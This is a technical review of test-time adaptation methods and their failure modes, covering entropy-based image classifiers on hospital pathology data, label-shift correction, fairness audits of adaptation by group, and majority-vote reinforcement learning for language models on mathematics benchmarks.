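Tent's average accuracy on Camelyon17 hardly changed, but its results varied greatly between hospitals. Its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of the 20 hospital pairs, and gains on other pairs offset these failures. DSBR started from the same models and did not collapse on any pair, so low starting accuracy alone cannot explain Tent's collapses.

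The rival methods failed on different datasets. DeYO gained more than five points on Camelyon17 but lost more than ten on Histopantum with the ResNet, and ROID lost almost three on MammoBench. SAR had almost no effect, possibly because its safety reset restores the original weights when average entropy becomes very low. Even a two-class model that has not collapsed may be confident enough to trigger this reset repeatedly.

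DSBR did not help everywhere either. On GliomaMRI, it lowered the transformer's accuracy from 37.2% to 36.5%. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33.3%, so the original model had learned little that adaptation could use.

Much of DSBR's benefit may come from moving the threshold between classes. Nielen and colleagues measured the ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a random tumour patch has a higher tumour score than a random normal patch. On Camelyon17, the unadapted ResNet had a ROC-AUC of 97.0%, and DSBR raised it only to 98.8%. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 97.0% corresponds to a best possible balanced accuracy of about 91%. By this rough estimate, a better threshold could have raised balanced accuracy from 87.4% to about 91% without any training.

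No method raised the average ROC-AUC across the four collections by more than one percentage point, and several lowered it. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to the entropy loss, which makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right. Tent lowered the ResNet's ROC-AUC on Camelyon17 from 97.0% to 93.9% while slightly raising its balanced accuracy.

### When classes are not equally common

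DSBR treats any difference between the classes' predicted shares as a bias. This suits hospital 5, where half the patches contain tumour, but could be wrong at a hospital where only 10% do. Suppose a model there is 90% accurate on each class. It would classify 18% of patches as tumour, and half of those predictions would be wrong, compared with only about 1% of its "normal" predictions. DSBR would still give each "tumour" prediction 4.6 times the weight of a "normal" one, so the model would adapt more to its less reliable predictions.

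The resulting harm may not show up in balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, however rare one is. Suppose tumour makes up 15% of patches, and adaptation raises accuracy on tumour from 80% to 90% but lowers it on normal tissue from 95% to 87%. Balanced accuracy rises from 87.5% to 88.5%, while the share of all patches classified correctly falls from 93% to 87%. A hospital might still accept this if missed tumours do much more harm than false alarms.

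The class-ordered ImageNet-C streams more directly test the assumption that classes are equally common. All classes are equally common in the full stream, but only one appears at a time. With the usual running average, DSBR's accuracy fell from 48.8% in random order to 38.2% in class order on the ResNet, and from 64.4% to 42.2% on the transformer. The 42.2% was below Tent's 53.0% and only slightly above the unadapted model's 39.8%. A slower average, which keeps 99% of the old estimate at each step, raised class-ordered accuracy to 46.8% on the ResNet and 56.2% on the transformer.

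The slower average helps because the classes even out over a longer stretch of the stream. But at a hospital where tumours are always rare, no amount of averaging would make the classes equal. The derivation suggests replacing $1/K$ in the balanced distribution with the expected share of each class, though that share would have to come from local records or a labelled sample.

### Dropping uncertain cases

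SAR, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines an entropy filter that skips uncertain images with a search for flat minima and the safety reset. On a vision transformer, Tent's accuracy averaged 37.2% across class-ordered, mixed and single-image streams. Adding the filter raised the average to 52.9%, adding the search for flat minima raised it to 55.8%, and adding the reset raised it to 57.1%. The filter provided almost four-fifths of the total gain.

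Researchers disagree about why filtering out high-entropy images works. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that low-entropy images contribute more to adaptation and that very uncertain ones can hurt it. Niu and colleagues noticed that gradients grew sharply before a collapse and then fell almost to zero. They concluded that some noisy images with large gradients destabilise the model, and used entropy to remove many of them.

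Nielen and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring each image's gradient in the original model and then adapting on subsets with small, medium or large gradients. The subsets gave almost the same results, whether adaptation normally succeeded or failed. They conclude that large gradients are a symptom of collapse. They measured gradients only before adaptation, so their test doesn't rule out harm from images whose gradients become large later.

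They suggest instead that the filter works because misplaced images gather near the decision boundary, where entropy is highest, and removing them opens a gap that helps merged clusters separate. If so, the filter still keeps any misplaced image that the model classifies confidently. It also discards data, which matters for small medical collections. Press and colleagues' experiment with initially misclassified images suggests that some of the discarded images would have been useful.

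### Seeking flat minima

A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. To find one, SAR moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. A single misleading image should then have less effect on later predictions.

This gives some protection against noisy updates, but the procedure doesn't check whether the predictions are right or evenly distributed. A state in which the model confidently labels every patch "normal" could also be flat. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of SAR and other repairs on ImageNet-C in tests by Niu and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. In the last column, the model goes through all the corruptions in class order without being restarted between them.

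| Method | Class order | Single images | Mixed corruptions | Class order, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| EATA | 31.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 23.1 |
| DeYO | 43.9 | 44.4 | 38.6 | 9.7 |
| ReCAP | 45.8 | 46.4 | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 | 27.4 |
| ROID | 39.5 | not reported | 36.9 | 39.6 |
| SAR² | 51.7 | 53.8 | 43.3 | 49.3 |

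DeYO and ReCAP select which images to learn from. DeYO checks whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object, while ReCAP favours predictions that are stable across similar inputs. Both did well on the shorter streams but fell below the unadapted model in the continuous test. Selecting images evidently slowed the growth of the bias but did not stop it.

SAR² adds two penalties to SAR. One discourages different features from carrying the same information. The other averages the features of all classes, giving each class equal weight, and penalises the model for assigning this average to any particular class. Because of the equal weighting, the classes need not be equally frequent. But SAR² groups images by their predicted classes, so wrong predictions can still make its averages wrong.

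Another experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that the starting state matters. Tent's accuracy on class-ordered noisy images was 2.6%, but it rose to 33.5% when they applied the two penalties for six steps before running ordinary Tent.

### Tying the model to its source

EATA's penalty on changes to important weights greatly improved its accuracy in the long tests of *RDumb*. For the ResNet-50 at the medium level, accuracy was 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it.

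Chung, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found that EATA strongly favoured some classes on ImageNet-C, even though its average accuracy was high, at 49.8%. A quarter of its predictions had a confidence above 95%. The researchers added one loss that pulls the features of each predicted class towards that class's average in the training data, and another that pulls them towards a running average from the new images. Accuracy rose to 51.3%, and the predictions became less overconfident and more evenly spread across classes.

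Tying the adapted model to the source model, like using a frozen teacher, preserves the source model's mistakes. At hospital 5, it would prevent a total collapse but not correct the bias. It therefore works better for long runs that start well than for shifts that immediately cause a large bias.

### Correcting class frequencies

Some methods estimate how common each class is instead of assuming that all classes are equally common. *CAMA* makes this estimate on the first few batches from the model's ranking of the classes for each image, because the shift distorts the rankings less than the probabilities. It then trains the model to be confident while keeping its average prediction close to the estimate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, CLIP's accuracy was 61.2% without adaptation, 62.0% with Tent and 79.5% with CAMA. Using the model's own average prediction as the target instead of the estimate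 reduced accuracy to 68.0%.

CAMA's estimate worked as well as the true class frequencies, but the classes in these benchmarks are about equally common, and the method smooths its estimate towards equal frequencies. The test was therefore easier than one on data from a hospital with few tumours would be.

DART, the method of Jang and Chung, learns the correction before deployment. They run the model on labelled training batches with many different class frequencies, and a small extra network learns to adjust the scores for each batch from the model's average prediction and average confidence. The network needs the confidence as well because under severe imbalance the predictions become so uncertain that their average looks even again. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DART raised the accuracy of a model with new normalisation statistics by 5.7 points when the most common class was ten times as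 frequent as the rarest, and by 18.1 points when it was 100 times as frequent. The model's supplier has to do this training because it requires the labelled source data.

ROID's output correction can be powerful but unreliable. On class-ordered streams, Nielen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.4% for ROID on a transformer and 2.7% on a ResNet. Niu and colleagues measured 54.8% and 39.5% respectively, so the implementation or the starting model evidently matters. When a batch contains only one class, shifting all predictions towards the most frequent guess corrects many errors if that guess is right and spoils the whole batch if it is wrong.

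*Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents GRoTTA, a method that stores recent images in a memory with equal room for each class and trains on this balanced set. It then adjusts its outputs to the uneven class frequencies of the current stream. When both the corruption and the class frequencies kept changing, GRoTTA beat the best earlier method by 14.6 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 10.5 points on ImageNet-C.

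With this separation, the model doesn't have to treat a rare class as common when making predictions. But without true labels, the memory must sort images by their predicted classes. If the model has stopped recognising tumours, the space reserved for them will stay empty or fill with normal patches.

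## Studies of real shifts between hospitals, cameras and populations

The WILDS datasets contain shifts that arose because different people collected the data in different places or years, unlike corrupted photographs and class-ordered streams, which test a model under conditions that researchers chose. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested how well existing methods could use them. Most methods did no better than a model that never used the unlabelled data.

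### Eight datasets with unlabelled data

The methods in these tests train on the labelled source data and the unlabelled data together, whereas a test-time method starts from a finished model and no longer has the source data. For six datasets, the unlabelled examples came from the target domain, such as 600,030 patches from the Camelyon17 test hospital. For the camera traps and the online comments, they came from other domains. Sagawa and colleagues chose each method's settings using labels from a separate domain, such as a fourth hospital.

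The table compares a model trained only on labelled data with two self-training methods. Pseudo-Label assigns new labels in every batch from the start of training. Noisy Student trains a teacher fully on the labelled data, then trains a student on the teacher's labels, and updates those labels only a few times. Scores are percentages, except for PovertyMap, which uses a correlation.

| Dataset | Task and shift | Score | Labelled data only | Pseudo-Label | Noisy Student |
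|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | F1, averaged over species | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| FMoW | Land use, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth, new countries | Worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | not tested | 0.42 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new fields | Average accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | 49.3 |
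| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecular activity, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, groups mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 66.6 | 66.9 | not tested |
| Amazon | Star ratings, new reviewers | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 52.3 | not tested |

Pseudo-Label lowered the score on six of the seven datasets where it applied, and Noisy Student raised it on two of six. The same methods worked on an older benchmark with a shift from photographs to sketches, so faulty implementations probably don't explain these results.

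On Camelyon17, Pseudo-Label lowered accuracy at the new hospital by 14 points but raised it from 90.6% to 91.3% on fresh data from the training hospitals. A supplier who tested only on data from the training hospitals would have seen an improvement. Across repeated runs, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of seven to eight points, both for the Pseudo-Label model and for the model trained without unlabelled data.

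Two changes that use no guessed labels helped more on Camelyon17 than self-training did. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, along with other alterations, raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without unlabelled data. SwAV, which learns image features from unlabelled patches before the model trains on tumour labels, then raised it to 91.4%. But SwAV lowered scores on iWildCam and PovertyMap.

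Sagawa and colleagues suspect that frequent relabelling is harmful. FixMatch, which also relabels the data in every batch, reached only 71.0% on Camelyon17, although it trains on altered images much as Noisy Student does. Test-time methods start from a fully trained model, like Noisy Student's teacher, but many renew their labels with every batch, as FixMatch does.

Half of the scores in the table are for groups on which the model performs badly. For land use, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region by three points, while training on true labels for the same unlabelled images would have raised it by 24. Self-training barely changed accuracy on the worst group of online comments and slightly lowered it for the 10th-percentile reviewer. These scores don't show whether other groups gained or lost.

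### Later tests on the same hospitals

Camelyon17 is smaller than its patch counts suggest. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes 455,954 patches from only 50 slides, with a patch labelled as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, so a test on 85,054 patches still covers only ten slides from one hospital. The validation hospital, whose labels Sagawa and colleagues used to choose settings, also supplied only ten slides, according to *Domain adaptation using optimal transport for invariant learning using histopathology datasets* (2023).

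*Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (2023) tested test-time adaptation on five WILDS image datasets. Its method prepares the model in advance so that updates on an unlabeled side task also improve the main task. In tests without that preparation, adaptation sometimes made the model worse.

Bahumanya and colleagues published the largest recent comparison on these hospitals in August 2026. They trained five networks on a related tumour dataset and adapted them to each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals separately, using 16 test-time methods. They also tested a shift between two collections of colorectal tissue with nine classes. Their main score was ROC-AUC (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks tumour patches above normal ones. Averaged over networks and datasets, no method raised AUC by more than 0.001. T3A lowered it by 0.134, ROID by 0.039, and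 new normalisation statistics by 0.016.

Accuracy can improve while AUC stays flat, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold between classes. In hospital tests, for example, Nielen and colleagues found that balanced accuracy rose by nine points and AUC by less than two. But a better threshold would probably have improved calibration too, and in the comparison by Bahumanya and colleagues calibration hardly changed for most methods. The updates may have been too weak to have much effect. Three of the five networks changed only their last normalisation layers and classifier, and each batch brought a single gradient step. Results can also differ in direction between hospitals and cancel out in an average.

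In 54 of the 2,958 runs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by more than five percentage points while AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would not have noticed the change. LAME and T3A accounted for 51 of these runs, or about 15% of all runs that used those two methods.

These results agree with the null result of Stable Feature Boosting on the same tissue data. Evidence for other kinds of medical image is still uneven. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier evaluations of image segmentation as limited in their range of tasks and image types, so its benchmark covers 20 methods and seven image types.

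### Test-time label-shift adaptation

A shift between populations may leave the images unchanged. If a disease is more common in men at one hospital and in women at another, an X-ray of a man with the disease can still look the same at both. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) presents an adaptation method for this case, which treats the label $y$ (the disease) and a nuisance attribute $z$ (here sex) as one joint label. The method assumes that the frequencies of the combinations, $p(y,z)$, may differ between domains, but that $p(x|y,z)$, the distribution of images for each combination, is the same in every domain.

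The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on source data to predict disease and sex together. With two values each, there are four classes. The training loss treats the four as equally common, which discourages the model from inferring the disease from the patient's sex.
2. Calibrate the probabilities on held-out source data, and count how often each combination occurs there.
3. Estimate the frequencies at the new hospital from unlabelled images.
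4. Reweight the model's probabilities by the change in frequency, then add them up over sex to get the probability of disease.

The reweighting in step 4 follows from Bayes' rule:

$p_t(y,z|x) \propto p_s(y,z|x)\,\frac{p_t(y,z)}{p_s(y,z)}$

where $s$ stands for source and $t$ for target. Suppose that in the source data 47.5% of patients are men with the disease and 2.5% are men without it. An X-ray clearly shows a man, and the appearance of his lungs is four times as likely without the disease as with it. The source model should still give him an 83% probability of disease, because nearly all the men it trained on had it. At a hospital where half the men have the disease, the correct probability is 20%. If the frequencies for men are reversed, it is about 1%.

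Step 3 uses expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for estimating frequencies that nobody has observed directly. It starts from the source frequencies, reweights the prediction for every new image, and takes the average prediction as its next estimate:

$\pi_m^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_m\,p_s(m|x_n)/p_s(m)}{\sum_k \pi_k\,p_s(k|x_n)/p_s(k)}$

Here $m$ is one combination of disease and sex, $\pi_m$ is its estimated frequency, and $N$ is the number of images. The procedure repeats this until the estimates converge.

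A simpler case with one label shows the effect. In an earlier example, Stable Feature Boosting estimated a new hospital's tumour rate at 40% when the true rate was 10%. The procedure here starts from the training rate of 50%, and its first estimate is also 40%. Its next two estimates are 33% and 28%, and it eventually reaches 10%.

The procedure reuses the model's own predictions but doesn't change its weights, so it cannot damage the model's learned ability to recognise a disease. Its objective also has a single optimum under weak conditions, so the result doesn't depend on the starting point.

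This method can still amplify a bias if the images themselves change. At the hospital where a classifier called 85% of patches normal when only half were, the excess would probably raise the method's estimate of how common normal tissue was. If that estimate came out at 85%, and the training classes were balanced, the method would multiply the odds of "normal" for every patch by 5.7. Sun and colleagues say their method is unlikely to help with a shift in the inputs that the frequencies don't explain.

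The source data must also include the attribute for each training example, though the new hospital doesn't have to supply it. Sun and colleagues filled in missing attributes with a model's guesses. When 94% of the attributes were missing, average accuracy on images of birds stayed at 95%, but on a dataset of online comments, average accuracy fell from 85% to 80% and worst-group accuracy from 79% to 67%.

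### Chest X-rays

The medical test used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with sex as the nuisance attribute. Sun and colleagues created the shift by resampling the images. In the source data, effusion and sex matched in 95% of cases. They built 21 test populations of 512 images each, in which the match ranged from perfect to completely reversed. Because the shift was artificial, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the assumption holds between two actual hospitals.

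A simple classifier predicted sex from these images better than it predicted effusion (AUC 0.973 versus 0.861), partly because breasts are often visible on frontal X-rays.

The ordinary model's AUC fell steadily as the link between sex and effusion weakened and then reversed. Models trained to ignore sex performed about equally well in every population. The adapted model did as well as they did where sex and effusion were unrelated, and better where the two were strongly linked in either direction, because sex was then informative again. Without calibration, all the methods did worse, and the adapted model fell well short of a version that received the true frequencies.

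Sun and colleagues did not report these results separately for men and women, but they did report accuracy for each combination of label and attribute on four standard image and text datasets. These accuracies allow a direct comparison between the model before step 3, which treats all combinations as equally common, and the same type of model after adaptation. The table gives the lowest accuracy of any group, in percent, with both versions selected for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

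| Dataset | Label and attribute | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | Hair colour, sex | 84.7 | 51.3 |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation, negation | 76.3 | 63.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxicity, minority group mentioned | 79.3 | 74.9 |

On CelebA, accuracy rose by six points for women who were not blond and four points for men who were not blond, but fell by 15 points for blond women and 33 points for blond men. Few men in the dataset are blond, so once the method has estimated the frequencies, it classifies an unclear photograph of a man as not blond. This is the right decision for average accuracy, but the rare group loses most of the benefit of balanced training. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose in all four groups.

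The paper's summary table is easy to misread. Sun and colleagues explain in the text that the column for the new method pairs the unadapted model's worst-group accuracy with the adapted model's average accuracy. On CelebA, no single model achieved both figures.

### Audits by sex, race and ethnicity

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that applied a test-time method to a real shift and reported accuracy before and after adaptation by sex, age or ethnicity. *Toward Fair and Accurate Cross-Domain Medical Image Segmentation* observes that medical imaging research often neglects fairness across domains.

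The closest study, *FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024), examines a shift between two ways of photographing the back of the eye, one common in specialist clinics and the other more suitable for primary care. Both kinds of image came from the same patients, so differences between patient populations cannot explain a change in accuracy. The adaptation methods still had access to the labelled source images, which gave them an advantage over test-time methods.

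One task was to outline the cup of the optic nerve head and the rim around it, which doctors use to assess glaucoma. The table gives overlap scores by race, where 1 is a perfect outline. CBST is a self-training method that balances its pseudo-labels across classes, and DAFormer takes its pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher model.

| Group | Cup, unadapted | Cup, CBST | Rim, unadapted | Rim, CBST | Rim, DAFormer |
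|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.703 | 0.773 | 0.496 | 0.650 | 0.334 |
| Black | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.345 |
| White | 0.694 | 0.794 | 0.499 | 0.719 | 0.329 |
| Largest gap | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.016 |

CBST improved the cup and rim outlines for every group, and white patients, who made up 76% of the dataset, gained most. The gap between the best and worst group narrowed for the cup but more than doubled for the rim. DAFormer made the rim outlines much worse for every group and produced the smallest gap in the table.

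In a second task, detecting glaucoma, the unadapted model had an AUC of 0.537 on the new images, barely better than guessing. The best existing adaptation method raised it to 0.633. AUC rose from 0.539 to 0.635 for non-Hispanic patients and from 0.501 to 0.579 for Hispanic patients, widening the gap from 0.038 to 0.056. Hispanic patients made up 4% of the dataset, or about 80 of the 2,000 test patients. Even if half of them had glaucoma, the standard error of their AUC would be about 0.06, more than three times the change in the gap.

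Tian and colleagues report that the change of camera made disparities between groups much worse. But in their glaucoma results, the gaps by sex, race and ethnicity were all larger on the original images, probably because the model was close to guessing for everyone on the new camera's images, which left little room for a gap.

Children's speech is a small example of unequal effects from actual test-time methods. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a 2026 survey, cites work by Shi and colleagues in which adaptation slightly reduced word error rates in speech recognition.

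 The gains differed from child to child, and the survey notes that the error rate rose for some of them.

Groups can also differ in how far their data shift. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, studied an extreme case in which the inputs change for one group and stay the same for the other. This might happen if the training data covered only part of the first group but covered the second thoroughly. A common remedy is to train the model to represent both groups alike in the new data. Havaldar and colleagues point out that this can move the shifted group's representations into a region where all the labelled training examples came from the other group.

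The researchers resampled four tables of records, including census and medical data, to create shifts that affected only one group. Overall error was lower than when both groups shifted, because fewer people were affected, but the difference in error rates between the groups was larger. Their method, which combines a weighted entropy loss with labelled training data, usually gave a better trade-off between overall error and this difference. They measured the difference with equalised odds, which compares true-positive and false-positive rates between groups and so requires true labels. A hospital with only unlabelled images could run the method but could not measure its effect on the difference between groups.

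Studies of supervised training do not fill this gap. For example, *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) compares results by race and sex, but its "adaptation" means training new layers with labelled X-rays.

### Measuring a change in a gap

Even with labels, an audit can easily get the direction of a change wrong. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examined audits that run an updated model and a frozen copy of the original on the same labelled cases. Their measure is the average change in the size of the gap, in percentage points:

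$D = \frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(|g_{u,t}| - |g_{f,t}|\big)$

Here $g_{u,t}$ and $g_{f,t}$ are the differences between two groups' true-positive rates in period $t$ for the updated and frozen models, respectively. A negative $D$ means updating reduced the gap.

The absolute values cause a bias. Even if the frozen model has no true gap between the groups, its measured gap will rarely be exactly zero, and chance differences in either direction count as positive. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the frozen model detects 50% of cases in both groups and the updated model detects 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second, the audit will on average measure growth of only 3.05 points, because it overstates the frozen model's gap by 1.99 points and the updated model's by 0.04. With a tenth as many cases,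 the average measured growth falls to about 1.2 points.

Auditing more periods of the same size makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Over ten periods, the spread of the estimates falls to 32% of its original value, while their centre stays at 3.05.

The choice of confidence interval also affects what an audit concludes. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of models updated at fixed intervals, each with ten periods and 1,250 cases per period. They counted an audit as conclusive if its confidence interval lay entirely within a margin of half a percentage point or entirely to one side of it. With one standard interval, 78 audits were conclusive and correct, 3 were conclusive but wrong, and the remaining 96% were undecided. With another interval, which has the same width but mirrors the first around the estimate, 376 were correct and 43 were wrong. Thirteen of those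 43 audits wrongly showed that the gap had shrunk. In one selected audit, the gap was estimated to have fallen by 1.9 points when it had actually risen by 2.1.

These simulations cover model updating in general, but an audit of test-time adaptation would face the same statistical problems, often with fewer labelled cases. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's rates separately, because a gap can shrink when the better-served group loses accuracy. The gap shrank this way in the DAFormer results for the optic rim.

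### Systems in routine use

Searches up to December 2026 found no report from a hospital, camera network or other service that routinely uses test-time adaptation and measures its effects. Suppliers may have unpublished results. Ceross and Zhu cite a long-running clinical evaluation by Davis and colleagues, in which updating a model could narrow, widen or leave unchanged the gaps between groups. However, clinical models are usually updated with new labelled outcomes, so this evaluation is weak evidence about models that learn from their own predictions.

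A hospital could produce the missing evidence with the kind of audit Ceross and Zhu describe, provided it kept the audited cases out of the adaptation and labelled enough of them from each group. The smallest group determines how much labelling the audit needs. Measuring a true-positive rate of 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 250 patients with the disease from that group.

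## Experiments on language models trained on their own majority answers

An image classifier gives one set of probabilities per image, but a language model can answer the same question many times and reason differently each time. Its most common answer can then serve as a pseudo-label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of test-time adaptation, called test-time reinforcement learning. It has produced large gains on mathematics problems, because the most common answer is often right even when single answers are unreliable. But when the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often, which is a form of confirmation bias.

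### How the method works

For each unlabelled question, the method runs this cycle:

1. The model writes 64 answers, choosing its words partly at random so that the reasoning varies.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and takes the most common result as the pseudo-label.
3. The method keeps 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if its result matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
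4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The cycle repeats over the same set of questions, with a new vote each time. Researchers call the most common result the majority answer, even when it has far fewer than half the votes.

The table shows the average accuracy of single answers, in percent, before and after training. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems of widely varying difficulty. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Alibaba made the Qwen models and Meta made the Llama model. Each model's name ends with its number of parameters in billions.

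| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

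The models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, but without the correct answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others. On MATH-500, the method did nearly as well as training on the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably improved partly by learning to finish its answers within the length limit, which may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, it solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word pieces), with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its accuracy on them rose to 71.2% and the average length fell to 624 tokens.

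### Why a vote can be more reliable than one answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case of two possible results. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a single answer is right and $m$ the number of answers. The chance that the vote differs from the result the model favours is at most

$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$

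The vote therefore converges quickly on the model's most likely answer as the number of sampled answers $m$ grows, whether or not that answer is right. If a model is right 60% of the time, a vote over 15 answers is right about 79% of the time, and a vote over 65 answers about 95%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right about 21% and 5% of the time.

Over many questions, the error rate of the vote approaches $\alpha$, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Collecting more answers doesn't change $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to identify these questions from the model's own answers, because a strong majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

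Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can win with far fewer than half of a model's votes. It wins with 20% if the wrong answers are all different, but loses with 40% if one wrong answer gets 45%.

This may explain why accuracy on GPQA improved so little. With only four options, independent mistakes often coincide, and several of the models started close to the 25% expected from guessing.

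Training can also make the majority vote more accurate. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points higher than the accuracy of its initial majority answers. Training on correct labels for some questions presumably improved the model's reasoning on others, so that some wrong majority answers became correct.

### How training strengthens a false majority

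Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Five answers agree on a wrong result, four are right, and the other seven each give a different wrong result. The five get a reward of 1 because their result is the most common. The other eleven, including the four right answers, get 0.

Zuo and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares the answers to one question with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the probability of an answer up or down. Here the mean is $5/16 = 0.3125$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.3125\times0.6875} = 0.464$, so the advantages are

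$\frac{1-0.3125}{0.464} = +1.48 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.3125}{0.464} = -0.67$

Each right answer gets $-0.67$, the same as an answer with a careless slip. Because the right result appeared four times, it is pushed down four times as much as a result that appeared once. In a simple model with one adjustable score per result, a step that raises the wrong result's probability from 31% to 41% lowers the right one's from 25% to 20%, which makes the wrong result more likely to win the next vote.

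Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that a weaker majority produces a larger advantage for each answer that belongs to it. If a fraction $f$ of the answers match the pseudo-label, their advantage is

$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$

The normalized reward for a majority answer is 0.33 when 90% of the answers agree, 1 when half agree, and 3 when only 10% agree. A reward that few answers earn is further above the group's mean, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cancel the difference. The least certain pseudo-labels therefore reinforce each matching answer the most.

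The total upward push on the matching answers is their number multiplied by the advantage of each. This is proportional to $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, where $f$ is the fraction of answers that match the majority, so it is the same at 10% agreement as at 90%. GRPO therefore doesn't give a weak majority less weight. When all the answers agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer contributes to the update, even if the agreed answer is wrong.

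### Accurate rewards from inaccurate labels

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. They call the reason a "lucky hit". Even if the pseudo-label is wrong, a wrong answer correctly earns 0 unless it matches that label. The untrained model's answers varied so much that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

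However, reward accuracy can be misleading. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, two are right, and the other 52 are wrong in different ways. Those 52 correctly earn 0, so 81% of the rewards are accurate, even though every positive reward goes to a wrong answer.

Rad and colleagues' $J$ is a better indication. It is the chance that a right answer is rewarded minus the chance that a wrong one is. In this example $J$ is $0 - 10/62 = -0.16$, so training on this question would make the model worse. The method can still help on average if the model improves enough from training on other questions where the majority answer is correct.

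### False majorities on harder questions

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) reports that correct answers are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of majority answers that were wrong rose sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME.

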